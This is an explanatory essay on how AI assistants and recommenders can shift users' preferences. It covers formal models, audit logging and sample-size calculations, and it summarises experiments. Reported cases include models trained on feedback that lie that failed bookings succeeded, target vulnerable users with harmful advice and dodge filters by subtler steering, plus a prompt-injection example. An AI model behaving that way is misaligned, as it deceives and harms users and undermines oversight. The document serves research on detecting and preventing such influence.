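Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function. Because the reward function never changes, an MDP has no direct way to represent a person who comes to want something else. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP:

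M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers anything that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). The transition rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change either.

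One action can have several scores when a person's preferences change. Ana might rate a purchase of shares at −3 in January and the same purchase at +5 in December. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. They argue that treating θ, the person's cognitive state, as part of the state and writing a single reward function does not remove the ambiguity. Doing so either leaves open which score to use or chooses one implicitly, most naturally the score given by the person's cognitive state at the time of each action.

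To measure influence, one needs something to compare with. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the person's successive cognitive states when the agent follows an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy influences the person. The optimization horizon H counts the current step here, so an agent with H = 1 considers only that step.

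The DR-MDP definition of incentive is broader than the one in the 2023 paper on manipulation, which required a path from the agent's decisions through the person to its score. The DR-MDP definition also counts side effects. If an objective rewarded random behaviour, and random behaviour happened to change people, an influence incentive would exist even though the score did not depend on anyone's state of mind. The definition also applies whether or not the person would reject the influence, so an influence incentive is not always pressure to manipulate, and a tutoring program should have one.

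For an assistant, the inaction policy is as hard to define as the baseline for judging harm. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise more caution about influence where the baseline is hardest to define.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His two states disagree about what the system should do:

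| Bob's state | Score if the system does nothing | Score if it shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The *real-time reward* objective scores each step by Bob's state at that step:

U_RT = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Influence costs 100 points at the first step, when natural Bob judges it, and earns 100 at every later step.

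| Horizon | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, although he would have objected at the start. (An appendix to the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the threshold is three steps under these rewards and in the main text.) Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

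Carroll and colleagues give the same rewards to an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her. If it does, she feels energetic and wants more nudges. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana, yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so a rule that depends only on the rewards and the transitions must recommend the same treatment for both. A complete description would include whatever makes the cases different, but designers would have to learn it from people, and current methods for learning rewards pick up much less than that. Version I faces both kinds of case. Coaxing Ana to build up a reserve could be like nudging Diana or like converting Bob, and her ratings might not show which.

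A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed rating, so real-time reward can't be defended by saying that natural Bob, if he minded enough, would rate the first step far below −100. He would have to lower his rating in proportion to the horizon, and the conspiracy theorist could then raise his approval to match, without end.

In another example, the person prefers inaction to influence in both her original and altered states, but the agent influences her anyway. In her original state, she rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In her altered state, she rates them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, an agent that influences her at every step except the last collects 185 points, while one that leaves her alone collects 50. If the ratings from both states measure the same thing, such as happiness, the agent has made her much happier and one might defend it. If she merely rates more generously in the altered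 state, the extra points don't reflect any benefit to her. Carroll and colleagues would respect the preference she holds in both states.

### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes Bob's case. It covers finite DR-MDPs in which the person has two possible cognitive states, an original one, θ₀, and a changed one, θ₁. Outcomes are deterministic. She changes only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach, and she never changes back. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s₁ the state just after the influence. The long-run average reward per step is

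r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT(the first h steps of π, starting from s and θ).

Suppose that some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max_{π′} r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where π′ ranges over the policies that never change the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

In words, if the agent could eventually earn more per step from the changed person than from the original one, a sufficiently far-sighted agent will change her. The proof rests on the fact that the agent pays the price of changing her once, while its advantage keeps growing with the number of steps. The strength of her original objection determines only how long the horizon must be. If natural Bob's score for the first step were −10,000, influence would pay from the 113th step instead of the third. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can change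 back, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

The condition is easy to meet, since the assistant only has to be able to make Ana easier to please. However, the theorem is about optimal policies, which training may not reach.

### Four hundred small remarks

Bob changes in one step that he detests, but an assistant that talks with Ana all year can change her gradually. Suppose she rates each of the year's 20 transfers when it happens, and the other 480 messages are spread evenly, with 24 before each transfer. In any message, the assistant can include a remark that makes her slightly fonder of simple plans. The remark makes the message a little less useful, a loss of 0.002 points, but raises her rating of every later transfer by 0.001.

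A remark before the first transfer affects all 20 transfers and gains the assistant 0.018 points. One before the eighteenth affects three and gains 0.001. Later remarks produce no net gain. An assistant with a one-year horizon would therefore make 432 remarks and gain about 4.1 points, close to the four points assumed in the introductory comparison of the two designs.

These figures assume that the effects last and add up. If each remark wore off after two transfers, none would be worth making. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) provides some evidence on this from experiments with manipulative wording by language models. It reports effects a week later, and less recovery after repeated exposure. However, Ana's transfers are about 18 days apart, and the remarks in this example are much milder than open appeals to authority or emotion.

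### Shorter and longer horizons

A shorter horizon would help Ana. If the assistant counted only the next two transfers, each remark would lose as much reward as it gained, so the assistant would have no reason to make any. With three transfers, training would reward each remark by only 0.001 points, but the optimal policy would still include all 432. Shortening the horizon can therefore greatly weaken the training pressure to make remarks without changing what an ideal optimizer would do.

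A short horizon also makes some influence impossible. Training with a five-step horizon cannot produce a strategy that needs ten steps to change someone. Some researchers recommend short horizons for this reason and because they make other influence unrewarding.

Other kinds of influence are rewarded only because the system's horizon is short. A misleading headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later, so a recommender that considers one step will choose it and one that considers many steps may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. In Ana's case, an assistant with a very short horizon might overstate the interest on a deposit to please her today, while one with a longer horizon would also consider her annoyance when the statement arrives.

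A single kind of influence can also become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence earns more than inaction in total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. When a system can influence people in several ways, changing the horizon to remove one kind of influence may make another optimal. A recommender might have a reason to use clickbait at short horizons and to foster addiction at long ones, with no horizon in between that avoids both. Whether real recommenders find such long-term strategies is still an open empirical question.

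Developers may not know how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but its target was how long the user would keep watching in that session, which depends on everything that happens after the choice. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain it on the results, with accurate enough estimates, it converges on the policy that is best over the whole period the target covers. Version I could choose each message separately and still come to optimize a year ahead if its developer scored messages by whether Ana was still a customer in December. Real systems don't fully meet the proof's assumptions, and nobody has yet measured how much that weakens the effect.

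### Whose evaluation should count

If adjusting the horizon does not solve the problem, a developer could change which of the person's reward functions the agent maximizes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward, and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything.

The *initial reward* objective scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the start, so the agent cannot gain by making her easier to please. A developer comes close to it by learning a model of someone's preferences once and then training an agent on that model. The *natural-shifts* objective scores each step by the states she would probably have been in without the agent:

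Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

A third alternative limits the agent to policies that are *unambiguously desirable*. A policy π qualifies if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≥ E_noop[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] for every θ in Θ.

Among these, the agent picks one that no other qualifying policy improves on for one cognitive state without making it worse for another.

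The table shows what an optimal agent does under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state, Diana starts tired, and a reader starts out trusting the site that offers her clickbait. In the remaining example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

| Objective | Bob | The would-be poet | The reader | Diana |
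|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him | Leave him alone | Honest news, with clickbait at the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Honest news | Leave her alone |

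The poet example shows why initial reward can lead to influence even though it gives the agent no credit for changing anyone's mind. The man's original self values a poet's life highly, so the agent leads him to become a poet. He ends up disliking that life, but this is a side effect that isn't counted in the score. By his own later ratings, he loses 10 points at every step.

Initial reward can also cause *lock-in*, in which the agent keeps a person in a cognitive state that she would otherwise have left. Suppose the system first meets Bob when he already believes in conspiracy theories. Its objective rewards it for keeping him there, and if he recovered by chance, it would pull him back. If Ana became interested in shares in June, an assistant that fitted its model of her in January, when she was afraid of losses, would have a reason to talk her out of it.

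Updating the model regularly may not help, because a person whom the agent has changed or kept from changing will often endorse the result. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her worries, and she ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. If a developer then asked her for new ratings, they would favour the assistant. The developer could not consult her earlier self, who might have found the outcome horrifying.

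A robot can influence a person's preferences without using words. In a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, a robot and a person prepare soup together. Each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate, and each time the person does one of these jobs, she comes to like it more. Suppose she starts out enjoying only the plates. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions, because each soup then gives her three chances to do something she enjoys instead of one. After three deliveries, the weight she puts on onions has risen from 0 to 0.875. A robot that maximizes her initial reward has a reason to keep her away from the onions, because she might start to like them. Neither robot tells her anything false, and a record of the game would show only the robot's position.

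Judging the agent against natural shifts, the changes a person would have gone through without it, avoids lock-in when she would have changed anyway. But the agent then gets no credit for helping her improve more than she would have alone. The developer also has to estimate how she would have changed without the agent, which is the same counterfactual that the remedies for riggable learning require.

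Unambiguous desirability permits influence if all of a person's possible selves welcome it. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The cook and the teacher each think their own career is better, but both, like the undecided Taylor, think that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may encourage either choice. Version I could likewise move $300 from Ana's current account to a credit card debt at 20 per cent interest, since any version of her would presumably rather avoid $60 a year in interest. It could not sell her fund if a cautious Ana would be glad and a patient Ana would be sorry. A single possible self with unusual tastes can rule out an action, so the rule often leaves only inaction, as it does for Bob and Diana. The assistant could ask Ana whenever her possible selves disagree, but the answer would come only from her present self.

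The paper assumes that the agent knows all these reward functions and how they change. The problem is hard even with that knowledge, and a real developer would have to learn this from many people in different states of mind, which would add errors.

### Scoring an action as if it had not changed the person

An alternative is to leave the reward alone and restrict which effects of an action count towards it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, for which it is hard to write down a reward and in which deliberate action can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs are an example, and Ana's attitude to risk could be another. The developer chooses a default action, ā, and estimates how the delicate part, Z, would develop after it. The agent then scores each action a it could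 take by

U(a, Z_ā) in place of U(a, Z_a),

which is the reward the action would earn if Z developed as it would have done by default. Influence on Z can no longer raise the score.

In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent can take a long path or a short one, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
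|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person were still on the path. The short path is then worth nothing, so the agent has nothing to gain by pushing the person and takes the long path for 1 point.

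The agent can still respond to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10 per cent of the time. When it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it took the short path, and its average reward was 1.43. They compared the agents by a score that deducts 11 points for barging, a penalty absent from training. The ordinary agent scored −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the agent with random actions 0.9. A designer could include this penalty in the reward, but the method is for cases such as a person's preferences, where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

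For Ana, the developer could score each transfer as she would have rated it after a year of neutral messages. The 432 remarks would then add nothing to the score, and each would still reduce it by 0.002 points, so the assistant would have no reason to make them. If she lost her job and became more cautious, the assistant could take that into account, because it did not cause the change.

To estimate the default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, applying a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or holding it at its present value. Holding it fixed is simplest, but for preferences this is close to initial reward, which risks lock-in. They also show that experiments alone cannot in general establish these path-specific effects beyond a single step. A developer needs a simulation or further assumptions, and someone has to decide which parts of a person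 count as delicate and find a way to observe them.

Removing the incentive to influence users does not prevent the influence. The researchers tested their method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only for delicate states that are *stable*, the researchers' term for states that side effects are unlikely to harm. If the articles that most interest a user also radicalize him, a recommender that merely predicts his interests will radicalize him without any incentive to change him. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, such a system could still have an influence incentive.

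Whether people's wishes about money are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Ana might keep her own view of risk through a year of honest and relevant messages, or the topics the assistant happened to bring up might alone shift it.

### Training on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to a *final reward* objective, which scores everything by the person's state at the end. This objective gives even less protection against manipulation than real-time reward. With a horizon of one step, doing nothing earns 10 points from natural Bob, while turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns 100 from the converted Bob. The agent no longer needs later rewards to make up for Bob's initial objection, because only the converted Bob scores the outcome.

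Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on its users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

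The experiments used four settings. In one, users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In another, the model tried to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. In a third, users were unsure about doing something harmful, made a choice after talking to the model, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they had gone ahead. In the last, users asked political questions and liked agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views.

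The researchers then changed the first setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognize them from notes in its memory and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of conversations, a chef named Mateo writes that he has shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises him for facing the problem and offers to help him look for its causes. When they describe him as gullible, it blames his staff and his wife and tells him to assert his dominance. Further tests, in which half the users rewarded harm, suggested that a model can also tell users apart by small differences in their first message or by how they reply to the model, although it had a little more trouble in some of these settings.

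This matters for preference inference because the training taught the model to work out what kind of person it was talking to and give them what they would approve of, which is what personalization is meant to do.

The safeguards worked only in part:

- **Safety training.** The researchers mixed standard safety data into each round, up to 75 per cent of the total, and harmful behaviour fell only a little.
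- **Filtering.** A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the settings about personal problems and politics, the model could still become harmful after training only on borderline conversations that had passed the filter.
- **Standard tests.** Two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model. Safety data improved the scores even where it did not reduce the harm.

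In the booking setting, the filter also changed how the model influenced users. Instead of lying about bookings, the model learned to steer users away from making them. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but had wondered whether the subtitles would tire him. After the booking tool failed, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested that he try a shorter film first. Everything it told him could be true. The filter had removed the falsehoods but not the reward for avoiding a bad rating, so training produced a subtler way to get that reward.

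Williams and colleagues also let the models reason privately before answering. Some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often the models justified the harmful answers that training had rewarded, treating them as good for the user. This makes the criterion of intent hard to apply, since a model might reliably steer people without any trace of a plan to do so.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users plausibly give such feedback, and that 2 per cent was enough in the simulations for models to learn to exploit them. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human judges in lower-stakes tasks. Later work has studied people more directly. *Evaluating Language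 Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The simulations show that models given ordinary training will learn to find and exploit vulnerable users if those users' ratings reward it, but they don't show how common such users are.

They offer less evidence about gradual changes in what people want. The users with personal problems already wanted encouragement, and in the failed bookings the model exploited what users could not see. The model had to change someone's choice to earn better ratings afterwards only in the setting where users were unsure what to do, and that took one or two steps. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method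 and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve. The experiment did not test anything like a year of conversation in which each message moves Ana by a thousandth of a point.

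## What an audit can detect in each design

In the experiments on training with user feedback, researchers knew which simulated users rewarded harm, so they could see the models exploiting vulnerable users. Someone who audits Ana's assistant after a year has only its records and her account. The case for asking is based on the assumption that these would reveal slanted requests in version P but not a slow drift in version I. Whether that is true depends on what the developer records and how large the influence is.

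### What a grant record must hold

Suppose version P's log entry for 14 March consists of a time, the words "sell $4,000 of fund" and Ana's approval. The entry would be the same whether the request mentioned only last month's loss or also mentioned the year's gain. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs to know what Ana saw, what the assistant then did, and what she would have decided after reading a neutral description.

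Standards for agent logs often leave out what the person saw. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, that audit logs of certain agent actions should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. The list does not include the wording of the request. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organizations that rely on consent to record who consented, when and how, and also what they were told. A savings assistant that met this standard for every transfer would have a record of the sentence about last month's loss.

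The full text of a permission request may not be enough to reveal manipulation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file built from the raw rows. The request looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows both the user's original restriction and where the file's contents came from, so the record needs to include both. The paper compares four approval interfaces that give users increasing amounts of information, and it warns that summarizing an action's consequences brings its own risks. An agent that writes the summary could slant it.

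A record of Ana's answer also doesn't prove that her answer determined what the agent did. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a spacecraft operator who selects "Reject" while the workflow submits the command anyway, and an officer who approves two cancellations, only one of which the agent carries out. In both scenarios, the interface records the decision correctly. *Guarded Commits* (2026) attributes part of the problem to agents that hold the credentials for an action while a person reviews it elsewhere, which lets the action go ahead without approval. It proposes a record that ties each approval to the evidence, policy and exact steps it covered. The software compares this record with the pending action and blocks the action if they don't match.

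According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), one specification's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as its recipient, so a log could meet the specification and still not show where Ana's money went. The paper adds that an auditor can test whether a log is complete only by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. If Ana's bank statement shows 21 transfers and the log holds 20 approvals, the assistant made one transfer without asking. With a standing grant, the log must also link each later transfer to the grant that allowed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends connecting every action to the original request, the scope of the permission, the data touched and the time.

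An ordinary log can't show what Ana would have decided after a neutral description, because she never made that decision. An auditor could show her the neutral version afterwards, but by then she would know how the fund had done. Other people could judge it in her place, but they don't have her preferences. A model trained on her past answers could supply an estimate, but the estimate would reproduce any slant in those answers. Planting requests that any attentive person would refuse, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, measures whether people are reading, but not whether the wording influenced their decisions.

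The most reliable method is an experiment in which the developer replaces the agent's wording with a fixed neutral description in a random half of the requests, then compares how often people approve requests in each half. The result is an average over many requests, and someone still has to decide which description counts as neutral.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose people approve 90 per cent of neutral requests and 97 per cent of those that the agent words itself. An auditor usually wants a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference (5 per cent significance) and finds a real difference of the expected size 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power). The number of requests needed in each group is then approximately

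n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. The first factor is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0291) / 0.0049, or about 191 requests per group.

Ana gets 20 requests a year, so collecting 382 would take 19 years. The effect assumed for her is larger, since she approves 80 per cent of plain requests and all of the most effective ones. The formula then gives 32 requests per group, and an exact calculation, which is safer when a rate is close to 100 per cent, gives about 40. Collecting both groups would still take four years. A developer with 10,000 customers like her sends nearly 550 requests a day and could collect 382 in less than a day. Ideally, each would come from a different customer, because one person's answers tend to be similar.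 An auditor can therefore learn that an assistant's wording influences customers in general without being able to show that it influenced Ana.

A difference in approval between the agent's wording and a neutral one would not prove manipulation, because the agent's wording may have been clearer or may have given a good reason that the neutral one left out. Someone would have to read the requests to find out. If people had stopped reading the requests, they would approve bad ones under either wording, so finding no difference would not be reassuring.

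A second AI can also look for slanted requests while the person is deciding. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions after talking with an AI. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose a worse investment fund or, while helping to build a website, to give it access to their whole home folder. Without warnings, it succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time. For half the participants, a weaker model read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation, and the success rate fell to 30.4 per cent. In the file-access scenario, where the AI was asking for permission, the rate fell by 39 percentage points.

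Even when the AI was honest, people with a warden took its advice 8.6 percentage points less often. Some of that caution was useful. When the AI asked for justified access to a folder, people with a warden typically offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files. The warden did worst in a hiring scenario, where its effect was not statistically significant and it often flagged an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. Its task was also easy in one respect, since each conversation lasted about ten turns and led to one decision. It would find nothing to warn about in a remark that moves Ana by a thousandth of a point.

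### How many people it takes to detect drift

To test for a shift in what people want, the auditor compares the average preference in two groups, one of which used the assistant. Researchers measure such shifts in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people differ from each other. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. For a shift of d, each group needs

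n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, which for d = 0.05 is 15.7 / 0.0025, or about 6,280. The table applies both formulas to a range of effects.

| Effect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Approval rises from 90% to 97% | 191 requests |
| Approval rises from 90% to 91.5% | 5,850 requests |
| Preference shifts by 0.3 standard deviations | 175 people |
| Preference shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 people |
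| Preference shifts by 0.001 standard deviations | 15.7 million people |

A rise in approval from 90 to 97 per cent is an effect of roughly 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting a preference shift of that size takes about as many people as the approval test takes requests. The gap between 191 and 6,280 therefore comes from assuming that slanted requests have large effects and that drift is small. An agent whose slanted requests raised approval by only 1.5 percentage points would be nearly as hard to detect as the drift.

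Permission-seeking agents have a practical advantage for auditors, because an answer arrives within minutes and every request is another chance to randomize. A person's preferences may take months to change, and each person provides only one result. The last row of the table shows why testing version I's messages one at a time would not work. If 50 remarks each moved people by 0.001 standard deviations and the effects added up, an auditor with 6,280 people per group could detect the total effect but not the effect of any single remark.

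An audit needs fewer participants if it measures the same people before and after. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier one multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it from 6,280 to about 2,260 per group, which is still a large study.

### One person's drift, and influence aimed at a few

Suppose Ana says in January that she would like 30 per cent of her savings in shares, and in December that she would like 15 per cent. The auditor can see the 15-point drop but not how much of it the assistant caused. Ana might have changed her mind anyway, because markets fell or she started to worry about her job. Switching the assistant off in alternate months would not show how much it caused, because the lasting effects the auditor is looking for would carry over into the months without it. To estimate how much Ana would have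 changed anyway, the auditor needs a comparison group of similar people whom the assistant did not influence.

A comparison group still reveals only average effects. If an assistant moved 5 per cent of its users by one standard deviation and left the others alone, the average would shift by 0.05 standard deviations, the same as if it had moved everyone by that amount. With 2 per cent of users, the share that sufficed in the feedback-training experiment, the average would shift by 0.02, and the auditor would need about 39,200 people per group to detect it. An auditor who knew which users the assistant was targeting would need only 16 of them per group, but the auditor may not know which cues the model uses to pick them out. Testing many subgroups produces false alarms, in about one of every 20 unaffected subgroups at the 5 per cent level.

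Influence in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If an assistant made half its users more cautious by 0.3 standard deviations and the other half bolder by the same amount, the average wouldn't change, so comparing averages wouldn't reveal the influence at any sample size. The auditor could instead measure the spread of preferences, which would widen by about 4 per cent, but detecting that takes roughly 4,200 people per group.

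### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers have run randomized experiments of this kind, though with fewer people. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to a chatbot, a human or both about personal issues.

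| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, each change was about 0.12 standard deviations. The odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 4.4), after adjustment for initial preference, and 2.25 times as high in the group that could talk about anything. The personal group also became less likely than the non-personal group to choose a human. That difference was not statistically significant for the group that could talk about anything.

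The non-personal group makes these results informative. Without it, the rise from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent could be explained by a month of news about AI or by answering the same survey twice. But that group also talked to ChatGPT every day, so the trial does not show what a month without AI would have done. Shi and colleagues also measured only whom people said they would choose, and did not track whom they actually turned to.

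Such work is difficult. The trial enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, mostly because the others had missed daily tasks or surveys. At that rate, an auditor who wanted two groups of 6,280 would have to enrol about 32,500 people. The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. The personal group was initially 11 percentage points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce in groups of about 330. The exclusions may have contributed to this gap, and adjusting for initial preference may not remove every difference between the groups. The groups were also too small to give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect below about 0.22 standard deviations, which is more than four times the drift in the example above.

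The researchers also used language models to classify what happened in the conversations. People were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had more often validated their feelings, shown affection or expressed empathy. Each one standard deviation increase in validation was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing AI. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so people who were already warming to AI may have drawn more of them out. If the behaviours do cause the shift, the influence is spread over many ordinary, kind replies.

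A change in preference need not be manipulation, though. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who talked to a stranger. The AI group also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may have learned something true about a service they hadn't tried. An auditor would still have to consider incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

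### Other experiments on changing what people want

A product that remembers its user is closer to version I than one that just chats. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of chatbot over five days with 992 people who sought advice about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and a control group's had no personal information. In all three groups, participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful day by day, and personalization did not speed this up. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions daily.

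People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot used the survey profile did not. In the transcripts, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster in the memory group, but that group reported no more disclosure than the others, so an auditor who relied on asking users would have missed the difference. The disclosure result comes from an exploratory analysis without correction for the number of tests, so it needs replication. The trial was designed to find effects of 0.30 standard deviations or more. It is evidence against a large extra influence from memory within a week, but not against a small one that builds up over a year.

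Longer trials are appearing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports effects of flattering AI over 12 sessions in three weeks. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, list other trials lasting three, four and 12 weeks. They argue that safety tests concentrate on single sessions and miss persuasion spread across many, which is harder to detect. They also note that people drop out of long trials, and that participants may behave differently if they know researchers are reading their conversations. Language models could estimate participants' attitudes from their messages instead of using questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations that need careful validation.

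A deliberately manipulative AI can change people's preferences within one conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people rated four options, three of them harmful in some way, before and after talking to an AI agent. Those who talked to an agent with a hidden objective moved towards the harmful options. Giving the agent established psychological tactics as well did not increase the harm. A reviewer who searches transcripts for known tactics might therefore miss conversations that did just as much harm.

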